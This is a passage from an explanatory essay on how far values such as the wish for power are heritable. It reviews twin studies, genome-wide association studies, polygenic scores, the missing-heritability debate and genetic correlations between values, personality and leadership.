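where a² is the additive part of heritability, m and f are the environmental effects of the mother and father on the child, and μ is the correlation between the parents' own values. Non-additive effects don't appear in the equation, because a parent passes on only one copy of each gene and so breaks up the combinations on which those effects depend.

On average across the eight values, genetic differences accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and the non-shared environment for 65 per cent. Parents' influence through the environment accounted for about 1 per cent, and other influences the twins shared, such as friends, for another 7 per cent. When the researchers corrected for measurement error, the genetic share rose to 37 per cent and the non-shared environment's share fell to 50 per cent.

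The environmental effect of parents accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in how much people valued power. A further 5 per cent came from passive gene–environment correlation, which occurs when parents pass on a genetic tendency and also provide a home that encourages it. For instance, parents who care a lot about status may pass on genetic variants that contribute to wanting it and also talk at dinner about who has been promoted.

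These small percentages can understate how much parents' influence makes their children resemble them. In the model, mothers' effect on how much their children value power was 0.11. Squared, this accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation, but it adds the full 0.11 to the mother–child correlation, almost as much as the 0.12 or so from genes. This split is rough, because the model predicts a higher correlation (about 0.25) than the researchers observed (0.15 to 0.18), and the parental effects were only marginally significant. Kandler and colleagues conclude that parents and children have similar values mainly because of their genes, but the evidence for this is weaker for power than for achievement, where they found no environmental effect of parents.

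In the Israeli data, children from religious families rated conservation higher than children from secular or less observant families (3.35 against 3.13 on the five-point scale). Uzefovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that growing up in a religious home promotes these values. But a family's religion is part of the shared environment, whose effect on conservation they estimated at zero. Both findings may be right if the effect of religion is too small for the twin model to detect. Alternatively, religious parents may pass on genetic tendencies that make conservation values appealing.

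Parents can also influence values without affecting these figures. Kandler and colleagues suggest that most families may teach children to put kindness ahead of giving orders. If every family did so with equal success, all children would value benevolence more and power less, but a twin study would not detect the effect because this teaching would not explain any of the differences between them.

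### Dominance and leadership

Social dominance orientation, the preference for a society in which some groups stand above others, is related to the value of power. Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues (2019), in *Correlations between social dominance orientation and political attitudes reflect common genetic underpinnings*, measured it in 1,987 Norwegian twins born between 1945 and 1960. Eight of the statements used to measure it concerned dominance, including "Some groups of people must be kept in their place", and another eight concerned opposition to equality between groups.

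Heritability was 37 per cent for dominance and 24 per cent for opposition to equality. The researchers found no effect of the shared environment on either. Their method could evidently detect an effect of 19 per cent, because they found one of that size on support for strict immigration control and for deporting the Roma.

In contrast, two earlier analyses of the same 394 pairs from Germany had put the heritability of social dominance orientation at almost zero. Kleppestø and colleagues point out that the German sample was smaller and much younger, with an average age of 34 instead of about 65. They also suggest that Germans may be more reluctant to express prejudice because of their country's history, which would make the questionnaire less reliable there.

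In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They report that earlier studies on average attributed about 30 per cent of the variation in social dominance orientation to genes and 10 per cent to the shared environment. In their own data, influences that only the twins shared and each twin's individual environment both contributed to the variation, while non-genetic transmission from parent to child had a negligible effect. They had expected genetic differences to matter more with age but found no significant change.

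The Norwegian study's questionnaire had only four items on social dominance, and its reliability was about 0.5. Roughly half of the variation in scores was therefore noise, and even if the twins in every pair had identical attitudes, their scores would correlate at only about 0.5. Better measurement doesn't necessarily raise the heritability estimate, however. The same paper describes an earlier study that combined people's own answers with ratings by people who knew them and corrected for error. The correlations for social dominance orientation were 0.66 for identical twins and 0.62 for fraternal twins, from which Falconer's formulas would give a heritability of only 8 per cent and a shared environment of 58 per cent. Part of the shared figure comes from the twins' parents being similar to each other, which the formulas ignore, but the result is still difficult to reconcile with the Norwegian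 one.

Even a firm estimate would not tell us how much people want power for themselves. A shop assistant with no ambition may think her ethnic group should be on top, and an ambitious politician may favour equality between groups. Holding a leadership position is more directly relevant, and researchers can ask about it without relying on people to admit that they want power. Richard Arvey and colleagues, in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy* (2006), compared male twins in Minnesota and attributed 30 per cent of the variation in holding such positions to genes. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues, in *Born to lead?* (2013), put the genetic share at 24 per cent in a sample of young American adults.

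Twins who want power equally may still have very different careers, because becoming a manager also depends on ability, health, self-confidence and whether anyone offers the job. Genes can affect several of these, so although the estimates for leadership are similar to those for power in the German children, the variants responsible need not be the same.

### Sociability and moral concern

Extraversion is a broad personality trait that includes sociability, assertiveness and cheerfulness. Twin studies of it are large and agree fairly well. Stéphanie van den Berg and colleagues (2014) combined data from nearly 30,000 twin pairs and estimated its heritability at about 50%.

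Sociability on its own is harder to measure in children. In studies that Arnold Buss and Robert Plomin summarised in the 1980s, parents rated their young twins, and the ratings correlated at about 0.5 for identical twins and around zero for fraternal twins. Under Falconer's formula, this implies a heritability of about 100 per cent, which is impossible if identical twins are only moderately alike. Non-additive genetic effects could be part of the reason. Parents could also be exaggerating the differences between their twins, if they come to think of one as the shy twin and the other as the outgoing one.

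Sociability is not quite the same as the need for company that Byrnes's account treats as a drive. A person may go to many parties because they find company rewarding, being alone unpleasant, or strangers easy to talk to.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* that Timothy Bates used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to study moral views in 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. The scale measures impartial concern for everybody's welfare and willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Heritability was 58 per cent for impartial concern and 42 per cent for willingness to harm, with little sign that the shared environment affected either. The heritability estimate for the whole scale was 52 per cent.

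The names of such scales can suggest more than the questions measure. *Measuring Impartial Beneficence* (Mihailov, 2021) argues that the items on impartial concern don't distinguish utilitarians from followers of Immanuel Kant, who can also think it right to help strangers. If Mihailov is right, Bates's 58 per cent applies not to a moral theory but to something like generosity towards people in general, which is close to Schwartz's universalism. The Australian estimate for universalism was 33 per cent, with a range of 0 to 47 per cent.

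By these figures, values are not unusually heritable. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined the results of nearly every twin study published over fifty years and found a mean heritability of 49 per cent. The studies covered 17,804 traits, ranging from height and blood pressure to personality and mental illness. Pope's guess of about half, in the LessWrong debate, was close to this average. The heritability of the German children's values was lower, at 26 per cent, or 37 per cent after correction for error. The wish for power is evidently no more heritable than many traits that are not goals.

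### Objections to the estimates

The twin method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Critics argue that parents often dress identical twins alike, that friends confuse them and that the twins may spend more time together. If these more similar environments make their values more alike, researchers will mistake an environmental effect for a genetic one. Falconer's formula doubles the error. If similar environments raise the identical twins' correlation from 0.35 to 0.40, while fraternal twins correlate at 0.20, the heritability estimate rises from 30 to 40 per cent.

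Kleppestø and colleagues cite a study that tested the assumption directly for political ideology and found that violations had a small or negligible effect. Twins raised in separate homes provide another check. Keller and colleagues (1992) found that the heritability of such twins' work values ranged from 18 per cent for altruism to 56 per cent for achievement. Being treated alike by the same parents can't explain those results, though adoptive homes can resemble each other.

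Researchers also disagree about what should count as genetic. Identical twins may receive similar treatment because they behave alike. If bossy twin sisters both end up running the school play, their teachers' reactions may strengthen a value that began with a genetic difference in temperament. Twin studies count this effect as part of heritability. Kleppestø and colleagues think this is right because genes started the process, but it means a high heritability can include a great deal of learning.

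Assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners similar to themselves, biases the estimates in the other direction. If two people who care about tradition have children together, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant variants. Identical twins can't become any more alike genetically, so the gap between the two kinds narrows. If g is the correlation between the parents' genetic influences, the expected correlation for fraternal twins becomes

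rDZ = ½h²(1 + g) + c².

If true heritability is 40 per cent, shared environment has no effect and the genetic correlation between parents (g) is 0.2, fraternal twins will correlate at 0.24. Falconer's formulas would then underestimate heritability at 32 per cent and wrongly attribute 8 per cent of the variance to shared environment.

The error could be larger for political views, because Kandler, Instinske and Bell cite a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. It is probably minor for power and achievement, since the correlation between parents in the study of German children was only about 0.12 for each. Researchers can estimate the effect and correct for it by including parents in the model, as both German family studies did.

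Nearly all of the studies also rely on self-reports. Random mistakes in the answers make both kinds of twins look less alike, which lowers estimates of heritability and raises estimates of the non-shared environment. When Kandler and colleagues allowed for unreliable answers, their heritability estimates for the German children therefore rose from 21 to 29 per cent for power and from 47 to 62 per cent for achievement. Reluctance to admit an unpopular wish is a different problem. If that reluctance is heritable, the questionnaire partly measures how much people care about making a good impression.

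The choice of questionnaire can determine whether a study finds any heritability. Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on a small set of basic concerns, such as care, fairness and purity. One study that followed twins over time found little evidence that these concerns are heritable. A signed review from 2014 attributes this result to faulty measurement in the first wave of the survey. The review appeared on The Righteous Mind, the website of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory and has an interest in defending it. But a later twin study did find substantial heritability, at 49 per cent for concerns about individuals and 66 per cent for concerns about the group.

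Small samples are the main reason to distrust the estimates for particular values. The uncertainty in a correlation from n pairs is roughly (1 − r²)/√n, and heritability is estimated as twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If the true correlations are 0.40 and 0.20, it takes about 2,500 pairs of each kind to estimate heritability to within 10 percentage points. The Australian, German and Israeli studies of Schwartz's values had between 62 and 138 identical pairs each. These samples are too small to establish that achievement is more heritable than power, or that either is more heritable than security.

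The firmest estimate for any of these motives is the one for extraversion, because it comes from tens of thousands of pairs. It is also fairly certain that genetic differences account for some of the variation in most values, probably between a quarter and a half once researchers allow for measurement error, since studies with different questionnaires and age groups point the same way. The Norwegian figure of 37 per cent for dominance comes from a larger sample than the estimates for Schwartz's values, but it needs confirmation because of the conflicting German results. The figures for power alone, 11 and 21 per cent, are only rough guesses. (Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA itself, which avoids the assumption about equal treatment.)

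Most of these participants lived in Australia, Germany, Israel, Norway or the United States, and all the Israeli children were Jewish. Heritability estimates apply only to the population sampled, so these studies provide little evidence about people elsewhere. Even within Norway, a twin study can't detect the effect of anything that all Norwegians have in common. Members of dominant groups tend to score higher on social dominance orientation in more unequal countries, and Kleppestø and colleagues expect a study of twins from many countries to find an effect of the national environment that their own study could not detect.

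## What DNA studies add

Twin studies estimate how much genetic differences matter but don't identify the variants involved. In the late 1990s, reading a few places in a person's DNA became affordable, and psychologists began to look for those variants. They chose candidate genes, whose known function made an effect on behaviour plausible, and tested whether people with different versions answered a questionnaire differently. One popular choice was 5-HTT, which helps regulate serotonin, a chemical messenger that some anxiety drugs target.

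*Personality Genomics*, a review of the field by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), reports that nearly all of these findings were false. The samples were small, and researchers often failed to correct for the number of variants they tested. At the usual threshold, a variant with no effect has a one in twenty chance of appearing to have one, so a laboratory that tests 20 such variants can expect one false discovery. In *Missing Heritability*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the failed studies had hundreds or thousands of participants, while the method that replaced them needs at least tens of thousands.

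### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) doesn't start with a guess about which genes matter. Researchers collect DNA and the same kind of measurement from a very large number of people, then test millions of variants one at a time. For each variant they fit an equation such as

y = a + βx + controls + error.

Here y is a person's score on the trait, x is the number of copies they carry of one version of the variant (0, 1 or 2), and β is the average change in the score with each extra copy. The controls include age, sex and ancestry. With so many tests, some variants will seem associated with the trait by chance, so researchers accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by a million. Because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, researchers count a cluster of associated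 variants as one location, or locus, and often can't tell which variant has the effect.

A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects for one person:

S = Σ βᵢxᵢ.

Someone with two copies of a variant weighted 0.010 and one copy of a variant weighted −0.015 gets 0.005 from those two variants, and a real score may add up millions of variants. Researchers then test the score on people who were not in the original study, because the score partly fits chance patterns in the original sample.

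They can also estimate how much of the variation all the common variants would explain if their effects were known exactly. One way is to check whether unrelated people who happen to have slightly more similar DNA also have more similar traits. The result, called SNP heritability, is a ceiling for any score built from those variants. (A SNP is a variant that consists of a single chemical letter.)

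### Why researchers compare siblings

A variant can predict a trait without affecting it. Suppose half the people in an American sample have Asian ancestors and half have European ones. Any variant that is more common in Asia will predict who uses chopsticks. Controlling for ancestry removes most of this problem, but Alexander points out that ancestry also varies within apparently uniform groups. For example, white British families with Norman surnames still do better in admissions to Oxford and Cambridge than those with Saxon surnames.

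Parents' behaviour can also confound DNA studies. If a variant makes parents read more to their children, and reading helps at school, the variant will predict children's schooling even if it has no effect in the child who inherits it.

Comparing siblings removes both sources of error. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each sibling inherits. If F stands for everything that the family's home and ancestry contribute to both children, then

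y₁ = F + βx₁ + error and y₂ = F + βx₂ + error.

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates F, and the difference shows whether the sibling with more copies tends to score higher. Researchers can get a similar result by including the parents' DNA in the analysis. A variant that a mother did not pass on can't act in her child's body, so if it still predicts the child's schooling, the reason must lie in the family or its ancestry.

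Byrnes's *Heritability* quotes figures from a book by the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer on how well DNA predicts schooling and height. A 2022 polygenic score for schooling explained 13 per cent of the variation among unrelated people, but only 3 per cent once researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the figure fell only from 34 to 28 per cent. More than three quarters of the schooling score's predictive power therefore reflected differences between families, compared with less than a fifth for height.

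Sibling comparisons don't remove genetic effects that depend on how society treats people. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children. A red-haired girl would do worse at school than her brown-haired sister, and a sibling study would correctly find that the variants for red hair contributed to the difference.

### Results for personality

The largest studies of this kind on anything close to values are of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness (compassion and trust), conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience. *Personality Genomics* mentions a 2010 study of 4,000 Italians that found no associated variants, and pooled studies of tens of thousands of people did no better. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality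 traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) had between 237,390 and 682,688 participants for each trait. It found 208 loci for neuroticism but only 14 for extraversion, 7 for openness, 3 for agreeableness and 2 for conscientiousness.

A year later, a consortium combined data from 46 groups of participants. The table gives the results for each trait from its preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025).

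| Trait | Participants | Associated variants | Variation explained by all common variants | Variation explained by polygenic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 662,617 | 258 | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Agreeableness | 611,037 | 39 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 641,167 | 131 | 7.1% | About 2.6% |
| Neuroticism | 1,136,711 | 703 | 8.3% | About 2.6% |
| Openness | 611,985 | 126 | 7.4% | About 2.9% |

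*Nature* published the final version, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), in September. It raises the number of variants from 1,257 to 1,260 and estimates that common variants would explain 9.3 to 13.3 per cent of the variation in scores on questionnaires of typical reliability. The journal's press release, on Nature Asia (2026), gives 7.4 to 10.6 per cent. That range matches the preprint's averages of separate estimates from each group, which allow a variant's effect to differ between groups.

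The effects of individual variants are tiny. Among the variants associated with extraversion, the median effect of one copy is 0.009 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. Such a variant explains at most 0.004 per cent of the variation. A candidate-gene study would have needed about 200,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, even at the ordinary threshold for statistical significance. Schwaba and colleagues estimate that about 16,000 common variants contribute to a typical Big Five trait. They found that genes active in dopamine and serotonin neurons were not especially important, which gives little support to the theories behind many of the old candidate genes.

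The consortium's comparisons within families included up to 50,725 people. The polygenic scores predicted differences between siblings about as well as differences between strangers, and the effects estimated within families correlated at 0.86 on average with those from the main study. Differences between families therefore account for little of the association between DNA and personality, but they account for more of its association with schooling. This agrees with twin and adoption studies, which usually find that growing up in the same home does little to make people's personalities alike.

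The *Peer Review File* (2026) gives some reasons for caution. One referee called the family samples modest. Another asked why the two sets of effects agreed less than perfectly for agreeableness and neuroticism if confounding was negligible, and was struck that the effects of variants on neuroticism in young and old people correlated at only 0.33.

Some of the associated genes may affect learning. Early results from UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British volunteers, linked the gene *CADM2* to risk-taking. *Replication and characterization of CADM2 and MSRA genes on human behavior* then linked it to several other personality traits in up to 140,487 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. According to *Personality Genomics*, *CADM2* and another associated gene, *FOXP2*, help connections between neurons change, especially in the frontal cortex and striatum, and may influence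 how people learn from rewards. That would fit Byrnes's account, in which genes can adjust learning rates, but two genes out of so many are weak evidence.

### Risk, leadership and political attitudes

Other studies have examined traits more obviously connected to power. Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues, in *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors* (2019), combined data on more than a million people and found 99 loci associated with willingness to take risks. Their polygenic score explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. Many participants had answered only one question about risk, which limits how much any score could explain.

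Zhaoli Song and colleagues studied leadership directly in *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* (2022). Using the jobs of about 250,000 people in UK Biobank, they found only a handful of loci associated with holding a leadership position, and estimated that common variants explain a few per cent of the variation in who holds one. The twin studies put the genetic share at 24 to 30 per cent. Again, the variants need not work by making people want power.

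Studies of political attitudes have been much smaller. Peter Hatemi and colleagues, in *Genetic influences on political ideologies* (2014), searched the DNA of about 11,000 Australians and Swedes and found no variant that passed the significance threshold. Single variants have such small effects on personality that a study of this size could miss similar effects on political attitudes, so we can conclude little from this result about whether genes matter.

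Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) did not need a large GWAS of political views because they used genetic scores from studies of schooling and cognitive performance. In about 300 families, siblings with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Comparing siblings rules out differences in upbringing between households as the explanation. But the variants were chosen for their association with education and test performance, so they may affect politics through what people learn or whom they meet.

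### The missing heritability

Twin studies attribute about 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in personality to genes, while common variants explain about 10 per cent. Geneticists call this gap the missing heritability. For extraversion, the two estimates are about 50 and 9.3 per cent.

*Personality Genomics* gives three reasons why twin studies and GWAS could disagree even if both were sound. A standard GWAS misses most rare variants and larger changes, such as deleted or repeated stretches of DNA. It also misses non-additive effects, because it assumes that each variant adds the same amount whatever else a person carries. Very large studies often use short questionnaires, and random errors in the answers lower the estimate. Correcting fully for this error would raise the SNP heritability of extraversion to 16.2 per cent, still leaving two thirds of the twin estimate unexplained.

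Larger samples bring a polygenic score closer to the maximum variation it can explain, but they don't raise that maximum. For schooling, *Missing Heritability* reports that increasing the sample from 300,000 to a million people doubled the variation explained, from 6 to 12 per cent. Tripling the sample again added only 2 percentage points.

In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond common variants by using the complete DNA sequences of 347,630 unrelated people in UK Biobank. Their analysis covered 40 million variants, including some found in only about one in 10,000 copies of the genome. They also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, so that both methods used the same measurements.

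| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from sequences | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 88% | 71% | 80% |
| Years of schooling | 41% | 35% | 85% |
| Reasoning test score | 41% | 33% | 81% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 19% | 87% |
| Ever smoked | 25% | 17% | 70% |
| Number of children | 15% | 8% | 49% |

Across 34 traits, the sequences accounted for 88 per cent of the heritability on average, about a fifth of it from rare variants. For 15 traits measured on a continuous scale, the researchers found no significant difference between the methods. The schooling figure still includes some influence of parents and family background, because the analysis compared unrelated people. Estimates for schooling were higher before the researchers corrected for where in Britain people were born.

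Alexander reports in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that both sides of the debate thought this study had settled it in their favour. The result for neuroticism shows how that could happen. Measured DNA variants account for nearly all the heritability estimated from relatives, but that heritability is only 21 per cent, about half of what twin studies usually find. So most of the missing heritability of neuroticism is the difference between estimates from twins and estimates from other relatives, rather than the effect of variants that geneticists have failed to measure.

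### Three explanations for personality

Miller held in the LessWrong debate that additive effects dominate. If so, better measurements and larger samples should eventually close the gap. Byrnes agrees about height, but argues in *Heritability* that most of the missing heritability of adult personality comes from non-additive effects. The geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks twin studies either overestimate heritability by a factor of two to three or measure something other than the direct effects of genes.

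These explanations make different predictions about relatives. Siblings share half of the variants that differ between people, and first cousins share an eighth. For an effect that depends on a pair of variants, the shares are only a quarter and a sixty-fourth. The table shows what a pure version of each explanation predicts if identical twins correlate at 0.45 and the family environment has no effect. The last column assumes a true heritability of 20 per cent, with the rest of the identical twins' similarity due to something specific to them, such as being treated alike.

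| | Additive effects | Effects of pairs of variants | Inflated twin estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Siblings | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| First cousins | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Most a polygenic score could explain | 45% | Almost nothing | 20% |

The evidence on siblings counts against purely additive effects. Byrnes cites a study of neuroticism by Deborah Finkel and Matt McGue in which identical twins correlated at 0.42 to 0.49, siblings at 0.07 to 0.14, and parents and children at 0.12 to 0.19. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* mentions a review of studies of more than 100,000 people, in which twin studies gave higher estimates of the heritability of personality than family or adoption studies.

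But comparing siblings can't distinguish Byrnes's explanation from Gusev's, since both predict a correlation of about 0.1. Comparing cousins could in principle, since one explanation predicts a correlation of 0.025 and the other 0.007. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 12,000 pairs of cousins who had all answered the same good questionnaire.

### How non-additive effects could arise

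Biologists usually picture non-additive effects as two genes acting on the same process in a cell. Byrnes thinks they more often arise because different temperaments can lead to the same behaviour. For example, people may seek company because they want to be loved or feared, and may dislike an activity because it bores or overwhelms them. Variants might therefore have simple additive effects on each underlying trait, yet complicated effects on the behaviour a questionnaire measures.

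He also gives the example of sports injuries, which might depend on thrill-seeking multiplied by weak bones. If 1,000 variants affect each trait, there are a million possible pairs, each with a tiny effect. Interactions could therefore still matter in total even if studies fail to find particular ones.

However, multiplication alone produces less non-additive variation than one might expect. Suppose thrill-seeking and bone weakness each average 1, and genes change them by t and b. Then

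(1 + t)(1 + b) = 1 + t + b + tb,

and only the last term is non-additive. If t and b are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the additive terms contribute 0.18 to the variance and the last term only about 0.008. About 96 per cent of the genetic variation would be additive, and a polygenic score would work well. Results are different if behaviour depends on how far a person is from the average in either direction. It then depends on t², and a variant that raises t makes the behaviour more likely in some people and less likely in others. The average effect can be zero, so a GWAS would miss it. Byrnes's explanation therefore needs many relationships of this second kind, such as being put off by both boredom and overstimulation.

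In a 2008 paper that supports Miller's view, William Hill and colleagues argue from theory and data that most genetic variation is additive, even though genes interact constantly inside cells. Byrnes replies that the traits they name are ones like height and blood pressure, for which he would expect mostly additive variation anyway. He also cites a 2017 analysis that could account for nearly all the missing heritability of intelligence and schooling, but not that of neuroticism or extraversion.

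There is some direct evidence of non-additive effects on personality. *Increasing homozygosity* reports that people with matching copies of more genes tend to be less open, as expected if some variants affect openness only when both copies match. The finding doesn't show how much of the variation such variants explain.

### Whether twin estimates are too high

Gusev relies on methods that don't use identical twins. One compares sibling pairs that share different amounts of DNA. Siblings share half their variable DNA on average, but some pairs share 40 per cent and others 60. If a trait's heritability is 40 per cent, the correlation between siblings should be about 0.08 higher among the pairs that share more. Differences between homes can't explain this, since the siblings in each pair grew up together. Another method uses parents' DNA to separate the effects of a child's own genes from those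 of the family environment.

In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev compares results from these two methods with those from whole-genome sequencing. The studies used different data, from Iceland, 23andMe and UK Biobank, but each estimated average additive heritability at about 30 per cent. Twin studies average 49 per cent across all traits. The comparison is rough because the sets of traits differ, but it suggests that twin estimates are about 1.6 times additive heritability, a smaller ratio than Gusev originally proposed. He also acknowledges that estimates for any one trait are often still very uncertain.

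All three methods are designed to measure additive effects, so a low result doesn't prove that twin studies are wrong. Wainschtein and colleagues allowed for non-additive effects when they analysed relatives, but their model combined those effects with the influence of environments that close relatives share, so it can't show which of the two makes identical twins so similar.

Twins raised apart provide better evidence, and Keller and colleagues found that their work values were heritable. Turkheimer notes that studies of parents who were wrong about whether their twins were identical generally support the assumption of equal environments. But *Personality Genomics* raises the possibility that people exaggerate differences between siblings when they answer questionnaires. Fraternal twins would then look less alike than they are, and researchers could mistake this for a non-additive genetic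 effect.

The evidence therefore goes against Miller on neuroticism, since additive effects seem to explain about 20 per cent of the variation. Given the studies of twins raised apart, non-additive effects probably explain some of the rest, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it. Turkheimer's estimate that DNA explains close to 1 per cent of differences in personality is now too low, since the extraversion score explains 3.6 per cent and also predicts differences between members of the same family.

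The twin samples for Schwartz's values are too small to favour any of these explanations. A polygenic score for power, one of those values, would need a genome-wide association study of hundreds of thousands of people who had answered questions about their values.

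## Whether common genetic variation can change one value alone

If researchers had a polygenic score that predicted how much people value power, parents using in vitro fertilisation could choose the embryo with the lowest score. Their child might grow up to care a little less about power than a child from another of their embryos would have. The child might also be shyer or more anxious, because some of the variants in the score would probably affect those traits too. How often such side effects occur depends on how much the genetic influences on different traits overlap.

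### Two senses of isolation

A genetic effect on one value can be isolated statistically or mechanistically. It is statistically isolated if some combination of variants shifts that value without changing the average of the others. It is mechanistically isolated if a variant acts on a circuit that serves only that value.

A combination of genetic variants can have a statistically isolated effect on one value even when each variant also affects another. In an invented example, variants A and B each increase the wish for power by one unit, but A also raises benevolence by one unit and B lowers it by one. People who carry both variants score two units higher on the wish for power than people who carry neither, but are equally benevolent.

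The reverse could happen too. A variant might act only on a circuit for wanting power and still correlate with income or health, because people who want power take different jobs.

### Pleiotropy and genetic correlation

Pleiotropy is the influence of one variant on several traits. A variant may change a protein that several parts of the brain use, or it may affect one trait through another. For instance, a variant that made people bolder could make them more likely to apply for promotion, and so more likely to manage others.

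A genetic correlation measures the overlap across all the variants that affect two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. If people inherit the variants independently of one another, it is

rG = Σ vᵢaᵢbᵢ / √(Σ vᵢaᵢ² × Σ vᵢbᵢ²),

where aᵢ is the effect of variant i on one trait, bᵢ is its effect on the other, and vᵢ reflects how much people differ at that place in the DNA. Variants that push both traits the same way raise the total, and variants that push them in opposite directions lower it. If variants A and B are equally common, their contributions cancel and the genetic correlation between power and benevolence is zero. Two traits can therefore have a genetic correlation of zero and still depend on exactly the same variants.

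Twin studies estimate the genetic correlation between two traits by correlating one twin's score on the first with the other twin's score on the second. If a girl's rating of power predicts her twin's rating of achievement better when the twins are identical than when they are fraternal, some of the same genetic differences probably affect both values. If the shared environment has no effect, this correlation should be hX × hY × rG for identical twins and half that for fraternal twins, where hX and hY are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities and rG is their genetic correlation.

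Researchers can make a more direct comparison by using GWAS to estimate each variant's effect on the two traits. The estimates for each trait can come from different people, so nobody needs to have answered both questionnaires. However, two traits can look genetically related even if no variant affects both. For example, if ambitious people tend to marry sociable ones, their children will inherit variants for ambition from one parent and variants for sociability from the other.

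### Overlap among Schwartz's values

The Australian twin study that measured all ten of Schwartz's values also compared every pair of values. Of the 45 correlations, 16 had a genetic part that the researchers could distinguish from zero, and 41 had a part due to the non-shared environment. The table gives the results for power.

| Value compared with power | Genetic correlation (95% range) | Non-shared environmental correlation |
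|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.71 (0.33 to 0.91) | 0.52 |
| Hedonism | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.71) | 0.24 |
| Security | 0.24 (−0.12 to 0.53) | 0.34 |
| Stimulation | 0.01 (−0.54 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Self-direction | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.34 |
| Tradition | −0.08 (−0.33 to 0.16) | 0.10 |
| Conformity | −0.10 (−0.45 to 0.19) | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | −0.18 (−0.59 to 0.18) | 0.12 |
| Universalism | −0.32 (−0.69 to −0.02) | 0.19 |

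The genetic correlations roughly follow Schwartz's circle. Power correlates most positively with achievement, which is next to it on the circle, and most negatively with universalism, which is on the opposite side. The environmental correlations follow the circle much less closely. All 45 are positive, even between values that should conflict. This may be due to the scoring, because a person in an agreeable mood will rate every portrait as more like them, and passing moods count as non-shared environment in a twin study.

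Genetic and environmental influences can also hide each other. The correlation that a questionnaire reveals is

r = hX × hY × rG + eX × eY × rE,

where eX and eY are the square roots of the non-shared environment's shares and rE is the environmental correlation. For power and universalism, heritabilities of 25 and 35 per cent (the correlations between identical twins) give a genetic part of −0.09 and an environmental part of 0.13, which add up to 0.04. The researchers observed −0.01 among women and 0.11 among men. From the questionnaire alone, one would have thought that the two values had almost nothing to do with each other.

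These estimates are rough, and the researchers advise readers to interpret only the sign of each genetic correlation. The 29 pairs without a significant genetic part may well have one that the study was too small to detect. The analysis also left out the shared environment, so some of its influence may appear as genetic. The result for achievement is especially doubtful because the researchers put its heritability at zero when they analysed it separately, and a value without genetic variation can't have a genetic correlation with anything.

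### Overlap with personality and leadership

In *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011) asked Canadian twins and siblings to rank two lists of 18 values and complete a personality questionnaire. They turned the rankings into seven value scores, none of them for power, and compared these with 20 personality traits. Of the 63 significant correlations, 35 had a significant genetic component. Many were unsurprising. For example, valuing self-direction had a genetic correlation of 0.69 with autonomy, and valuing other people's welfare had one of 0.47 with nurturance.

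Dominance, the trait closest to a wish for power, gave mixed results. It had a genetic correlation of 0.44 with self-direction, but its links with achievement and conformity seemed to come from the shared environment. An earlier analysis of the same sample had found no genetic contribution to dominance and had attributed 38 per cent of the variation to the shared environment, which is unusual for a personality trait. The genetic comparisons used only 93 identical and 50 fraternal pairs, and the items within each value score agreed poorly with one another. (In Norway, Kleppestø and colleagues traced the links between social dominance orientation and political attitudes to common genetic influences.)

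DNA studies have far larger samples, but they measure what people do more often than what they value. Song and colleagues used UK Biobank data to estimate the genetic correlations between holding a leadership position and a range of other traits.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with leadership | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Extraversion | 0.51 | 0.01 to 1.01 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
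| Intelligence | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Years of schooling | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.24 |
| Height | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.19 | −0.26 to −0.11 |

Extraversion includes sociability, so some of the variants that make people enjoy company may also help them become managers. But the estimate is so uncertain that the overlap could be anything from almost none to complete. For senior leaders, such as chief executives, the genetic correlation with bipolar disorder was higher, at 0.24.

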